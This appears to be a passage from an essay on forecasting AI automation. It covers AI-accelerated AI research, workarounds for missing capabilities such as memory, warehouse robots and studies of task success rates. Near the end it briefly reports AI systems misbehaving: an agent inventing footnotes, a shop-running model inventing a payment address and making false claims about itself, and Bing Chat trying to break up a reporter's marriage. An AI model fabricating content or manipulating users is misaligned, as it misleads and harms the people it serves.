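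The comparison of 9% with 15% is less reassuring than it looks. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 9% | 15% |
| People's work is only a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole gain came with the latest 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

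Each change is plausible. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models in one estimate, the benefits of AI do seem to have arrived late, and one recent study puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. So the answer can go either way. The fourfold gain is also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues combine this figure for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

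Even if the feedback is strong enough now, it might weaken later. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI could improve rapidly at tasks that computers can check, such as optimising code, but much more slowly at the rest of the economy's work.

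Forecasters are also uncertain. In August 2025, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance, and the median expert a 20% chance, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In May 2026, Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's report, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

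### How would we know that coding is no longer the limit?

If something other than coding were limiting AI research, the clearest sign would be that models keep getting better at coding while research stops speeding up. Work would also pile up at other stages. This backlog has already begun to form at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

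A pile of untested ideas could mean that the company lacks computing power or that it lacks the judgement to pick the best ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. In our example, instant coding leaves 40 days of waiting and 20 of judgement. If twice the computing power halved the wait, the project would go 1.5 times as fast. If twice the researchers halved the time for judgement, it would go 1.2 times as fast. With both, it would go twice as fast. Answers like these would suggest that computing power was now the tighter limit, though managers might guess badly. A company could get better evidence by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, but that would be expensive.

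If a lack of resources is holding back agents that work alone, giving them more should help. The two Opus agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left much of their budget unspent, so a lack of computing power can't have been their main problem.

Outsiders can't yet do this for a whole company. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, and very little on how that compares with spending on salaries and experiments. Anthropic already samples thousands of tasks from its work records for its index. It could also record how long each task waited for a person or a chip.

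## Can AI work around a missing capability, and do new gaps then appear?

A forecaster who correctly identifies something AI can't do can still misjudge how much it matters. They may overlook a workaround and underestimate how much work AI can already automate, or assume that nothing else is missing and overestimate how much it could automate once the gap closes.

### Notes in place of memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored AI models on ten groups of mental abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new memories. Developers still use such models on large software projects by putting a whole codebase into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. The paper calls this a "capability contortion", because a strong ability makes up for a weak one.

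The drawback is that the model has to reread everything. If an assistant adds ten pages of notes every working day and rereads all of them each morning, after 250 days it will have written 2,500 pages and read about 314,000. Searching the notes requires less reading, but a search returns only what matches the query, so it may miss an unusual but important fact about a client.

Long contexts can also overload a model's attention, and Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the method would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That prediction now looks too pessimistic for self-contained tasks, since the best models of late 2026 complete some that take a person about a week. It may still be right for jobs, where people build up background knowledge over months. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (August 2026) still lists lasting memory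 and long-term adaptation among the weaknesses of many systems.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that such workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". This warning is useful for judging how intelligent a system is. But whether a system remembers a client or looks her up doesn't affect an estimate of automatable work, as long as the work is good enough and cheap enough.

### Many attempts in place of quick learning

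A teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours. By August 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours, but the company was still working up to highways and snow, as the programmer Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*.

A million hours is as much driving practice as 10,000 teenagers get combined. But Waymo can copy what one system has learned to every car, while each teenager has to start from nothing. Slow learning can therefore be acceptable for a skill that millions of people use.

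Training by trial and error becomes impractical when each attempt takes a long time. Developers often let a model try a task and adjust it after each success or failure, which Newman says yields roughly one bit of information per attempt. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts to learn. If each lasts five minutes, 1,000 copies of the model need 50 minutes. If each lasts a month, they need ten months, and someone has to find 10,000 month-long projects and judge the results. Models may work faster than people, and detailed feedback teaches more than a pass or fail, but neither helps much with a task that only one laboratory does.

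### A person for the missing step

*The Shape of AI*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. This took two days, and the researchers estimated that it would have taken people about 12 work-years. The model screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases.

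If we count only reviews that AI could finish alone, it automated none of the 12. But if an expert spent two weeks on each review, the total would be about half a work-year instead of 12, a saving of 96%. The expert might need longer than that. Mollick says these two gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, so there were presumably other mistakes to find.

This workaround can get harder as AI gets faster. Newman imagines a worker who arrives each morning to find that AI has done two weeks of work overnight. The worker would have to catch up on all of it before contributing anything, and would be behind again by the next morning.

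### A warehouse where robots don't pick

A firm can also change the workplace so that a machine doesn't need the missing capability. According to Xconomy's *Kiva’s Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide*, Mick Mountz, an executive at the failed online grocer Webvan, realised that warehouse workers are very good at recognising and grabbing items but waste much of their time walking to them. He co-founded Kiva, whose robots carry whole shelves to the workers, so the robots never have to recognise or grasp a product.

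*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) reported that this at least doubled workers' productivity. If so, robots that couldn't pick up individual items cut the labour per order by at least half. The figure comes from Mountz and his co-founders, who were selling the system, but Amazon evidently found it worthwhile, since it had more than 15,000 of the robots by the end of 2014 (*Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014). *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (2024) described a system in which people still took items off the shelves and put new stock on them.

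Amazon had to adapt its buildings to its robots. Amazon's *Bots by the numbers* explains that barcodes on the floor help the robots navigate. The Engineer's *Inside Amazon's technology test bed* describes caged areas the size of football pitches, where staff can't simply walk in to pick up a fallen item or repair a robot. This makes sense for a company that controls the building and ships a huge number of orders, but a cleaning company can't put cages and barcodes in its customers' homes.

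The redesign also makes the remaining gap easier to close. A machine that replaces the picker can stay at one workstation, so it needs dexterity but doesn't have to walk.

### When can a strong ability cover for a weak one?

People also work around physical limits. Someone who can't reach an object by stretching her arm can lean forward. Mandischer, Füller and colleagues (2025) studied such pairs of abilities in *Conjugated Capabilities* so that a robot working with a disabled person would take over only what the person really can't do.

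They compare the level of each capability that an action requires with the level the person has. The difference is

δ = required level − person's level.

A positive δ is a deficit and a negative δ is a reserve. Suppose picking up a part requires level 4 in reaching and level 1 in bending, and a worker has level 2 in reaching and level 4 in bending. If we check each capability separately, we conclude that she can't do it, because she has a deficit of 2 in reaching. But if leaning forward lowers the reaching requirement to 2 and raises the bending requirement to 3, she can do it.

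The set of required capabilities, R(t) in the first section, therefore depends on how someone does the task.

Mandischer and colleagues also looked at 476 profiles of Austrian rehabilitation patients and found that scores for different physical capabilities tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.52. They consider a correlation necessary but not sufficient to show that two capabilities are linked in this way, since one injury can affect both or a therapist may simply give both the same score.

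A high correlation between abilities can make it harder to work around a missing one. A worker who can't reach far may also have trouble bending, which she would need to do to compensate. AI may have the same problem if a model that is bad at learning from experience is also bad at choosing what to write in its notes.

### Is "everything but one" a possible system?

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a system that scores 90% on their test but zero for storing memories, much like the system assumed in a missing-one estimate. They say it would have a kind of amnesia. But they stress that the abilities they score separately depend heavily on one another. Advanced mathematics, for example, requires both reasoning and mathematical knowledge.

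Newman suspects a similar link between efficient learning and long projects. Finishing one part of a project helps a programmer understand the rest, and many small insights may eventually lead her to rethink the whole design. If a manager gives each part to a separate AI agent and then discards the agent's memory, those insights are lost. A system that could run a year-long project but couldn't learn along the way may therefore be impossible.

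This would change the estimate. Suppose 30 of 100 hours of work need learning on the job, and another 20 consist of long projects that seem to need only planning. If planning such long projects also depends on learning, an AI that can't learn on the job would be unable to do 50 of the hours, not just 30. For the same reason, adding learning could let AI do more work than a list of requirements suggests.

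The evidence so far suggests that AI's other abilities depend only partly on the missing one. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the overall score on Hendrycks's test rose from 27% to 57% while the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Newman doubted that models could learn genuinely new ideas within a session, because they couldn't solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only a few examples of each rule. Models have since become very good at such puzzles without any lasting form of learning. Large gains like these don't show that every other ability could reach human level without the missing one.

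### Does AI improve everywhere at once?

If one missing capability blocked a large group of tasks, we would expect AI to improve suddenly at all of them when it gained that capability. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps. The paper calls sudden gains on a narrow set of tasks "crashing waves" and gradual gains on most tasks a "rising tide".

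They used O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, according to GPT-4. They had 41 models respond to realistic examples of these tasks and asked people with experience in the occupation to rate the responses. A response counted as a success if it was at least minimally sufficient, meaning a manager would accept it without edits. The table compares the preliminary results from March 2026 with those from the larger study in July.

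| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 17,205 | over 60,000 |
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Fall in success when a task takes ten times as long | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Time for the achievable task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success rate on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

Both versions support the rising tide, because newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. In METR's data on software and research tasks, success rates fall much more steeply as tasks get longer. Starting from the same 60%, making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate by about 26 points. When success falls that steeply with length, improving models can quickly go from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them.

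Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task explains the difference. A program with one bad bug may not run, while a training plan with one weak paragraph is still usable. They checked two other explanations, METR's very short tasks and errors in the reported task lengths, and found that neither accounts for much of the difference.

The doubling time is less impressive than it looks because, when success hardly depends on task length, even a small general improvement lets AI complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

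The study is good evidence against a single big gap in AI's ability to do self-contained writing and analysis. It is much weaker evidence about learning on the job, because every prompt contained all the information the task required. The survey also left out work that involves opening files, using software or talking to people repeatedly. A smooth average can also hide sudden gains on individual tasks. If AI suddenly became able to do one task in March and another in June, the average over thousands of tasks would still rise gradually.

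### Flaws that nobody had noticed

Newman attended SIGGRAPH, an annual computer graphics conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films added something important that the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows, diffuse lighting or the way light interacts with texture. He would marvel at how real an adventurer in torchlight looked. A year later, after seeing an algorithm that made hair move naturally, he would laugh at how cartoonish the adventurer's hair had been.

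The hair had been wrong all along, but larger flaws had hidden it. Newman thinks the same happens with AI, where each new model is so impressive that people can't see what it lacks until a better one comes out. His example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said at the launch of GPT-5 that AI would be generally intelligent once it learned continuously. Newman had never heard him mention that gap before.

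The analogy is limited because films became good enough for most audiences long before they were perfect. Similarly, an unnoticed flaw in an AI system matters for automation only if it makes the work unacceptable.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from many occupations, may have flaws that do matter. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effect remained small. Slow adoption may partly explain this, but the article argues that such tests have to use clean, closed tasks and so miss the messier parts of the work.

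### When one fix releases a whole field

Mollick argues in the other direction, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes found that progress often stalled because of a single technical or social problem. He called such a problem a reverse salient, after the part of a military front line that lags behind the rest. When someone solves it, the whole system can advance quickly.

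Mollick's example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which came out in late 2025. AI could already summarise a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and they looked dull. Once AI could produce images with clear, correct text, Google's NotebookLM could draw each slide as a picture. Better images also improved documents and other visual communication.

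The fix helped so much because the other abilities were already there, some for more than a year. A forecaster who expected the fix to come from better slide code would have tracked the wrong capability, since image generation made that code unnecessary. The new slides also had their own gap, because users couldn't yet edit them.

Mollick expects many such jumps, because AI companies concentrate on whatever is visibly holding their systems back. This suggests well-known gaps may close faster than past progress would imply, while unnoticed ones stay open. He doesn't expect the jumps to replace consultants, who also have to win people over and work out what a client really needs. Some of the next obstacles may not be gaps in ability. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, companies would still have to recruit patients for trials and wait for the results.

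### A researcher tests AI on his own job

The Epoch AI article also describes how its author tried to automate three of his own tasks in early 2026, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The last column gives the date by which he thought AI would have an even chance of doing the task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | What went wrong | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of an economic model | Many predictions differed from the original's, and some features were missing | late 2027 |
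| Write an article from survey data | Factual errors, unsupported claims and stiff writing | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | One agent couldn't copy all the text, and another invented the footnotes | mid-2028 |

The AI's inability to learn on the job explains only some of these failures. The researcher says the AI knew too little about his preferences when it wrote the article, and a colleague would have learned those over time. But knowing his preferences wouldn't have corrected the economic model's predictions, and copying text from one window to another doesn't take months of experience.

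Being able to notice mistakes wouldn't have been enough either. Lacking that ability is a better candidate for a single cause, since it would explain the wrong predictions, the unsupported claims and the invented footnotes. But the researcher pointed out what was wrong in about forty comments on the model's article, and the second and third drafts still contained many errors, some of them new.

Helen Toner describes a similar mixture in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. An AI model running a small shop at Anthropic invented an address for payments, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told someone it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer. It's hard to think of one capability that would have prevented all three, unless we define it as broadly as "common sense".

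The Epoch test was small, and the researcher chose tasks that would show a wide range of weaknesses, so it's no surprise that he found several. More experienced users might have got better results, and AI companies have since released better models. The researcher's most useful point is that if AI learned to prepare good podcast questions, the bottleneck in his work would move to asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He therefore expects to keep his job for several years after AI can do all three tasks.

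### How to tell before the capability arrives

A simple first step is to record every reason AI fails at a task, not just the first, because closing one gap fixes only the failures that have no other cause.

Researchers can also supply the missing capability themselves and see what still fails. In their survey, Mertens and his co-authors supplied the missing information by using prompts that contained everything a worker would normally have to look up. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models still failed at almost 30% of text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, so missing information wasn't their only problem. However, facts in a prompt can't replace skill that comes from practice.

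For learning on the job, a firm could give an AI system the notes, corrections and examples that an employee has collected over six months. It could give the same material to a capable new employee and compare the results:

- If both do the job well, written notes can replace learning in that job, and the remaining question is what they cost.
- If the new employee succeeds and the AI fails, the AI lacks something else, and learning wasn't the last gap.
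- If both fail, the notes probably leave out something that people learn only through practice. A workaround based on notes won't be enough, though the AI may have other gaps as well.

Such a trial should last about as long as the real work. As Newman understands it, Microsoft and OpenAI had tested an early version of Bing Chat mostly in short, practical exchanges. When a New York Times reporter later talked to it at length, it tried to break up his marriage.
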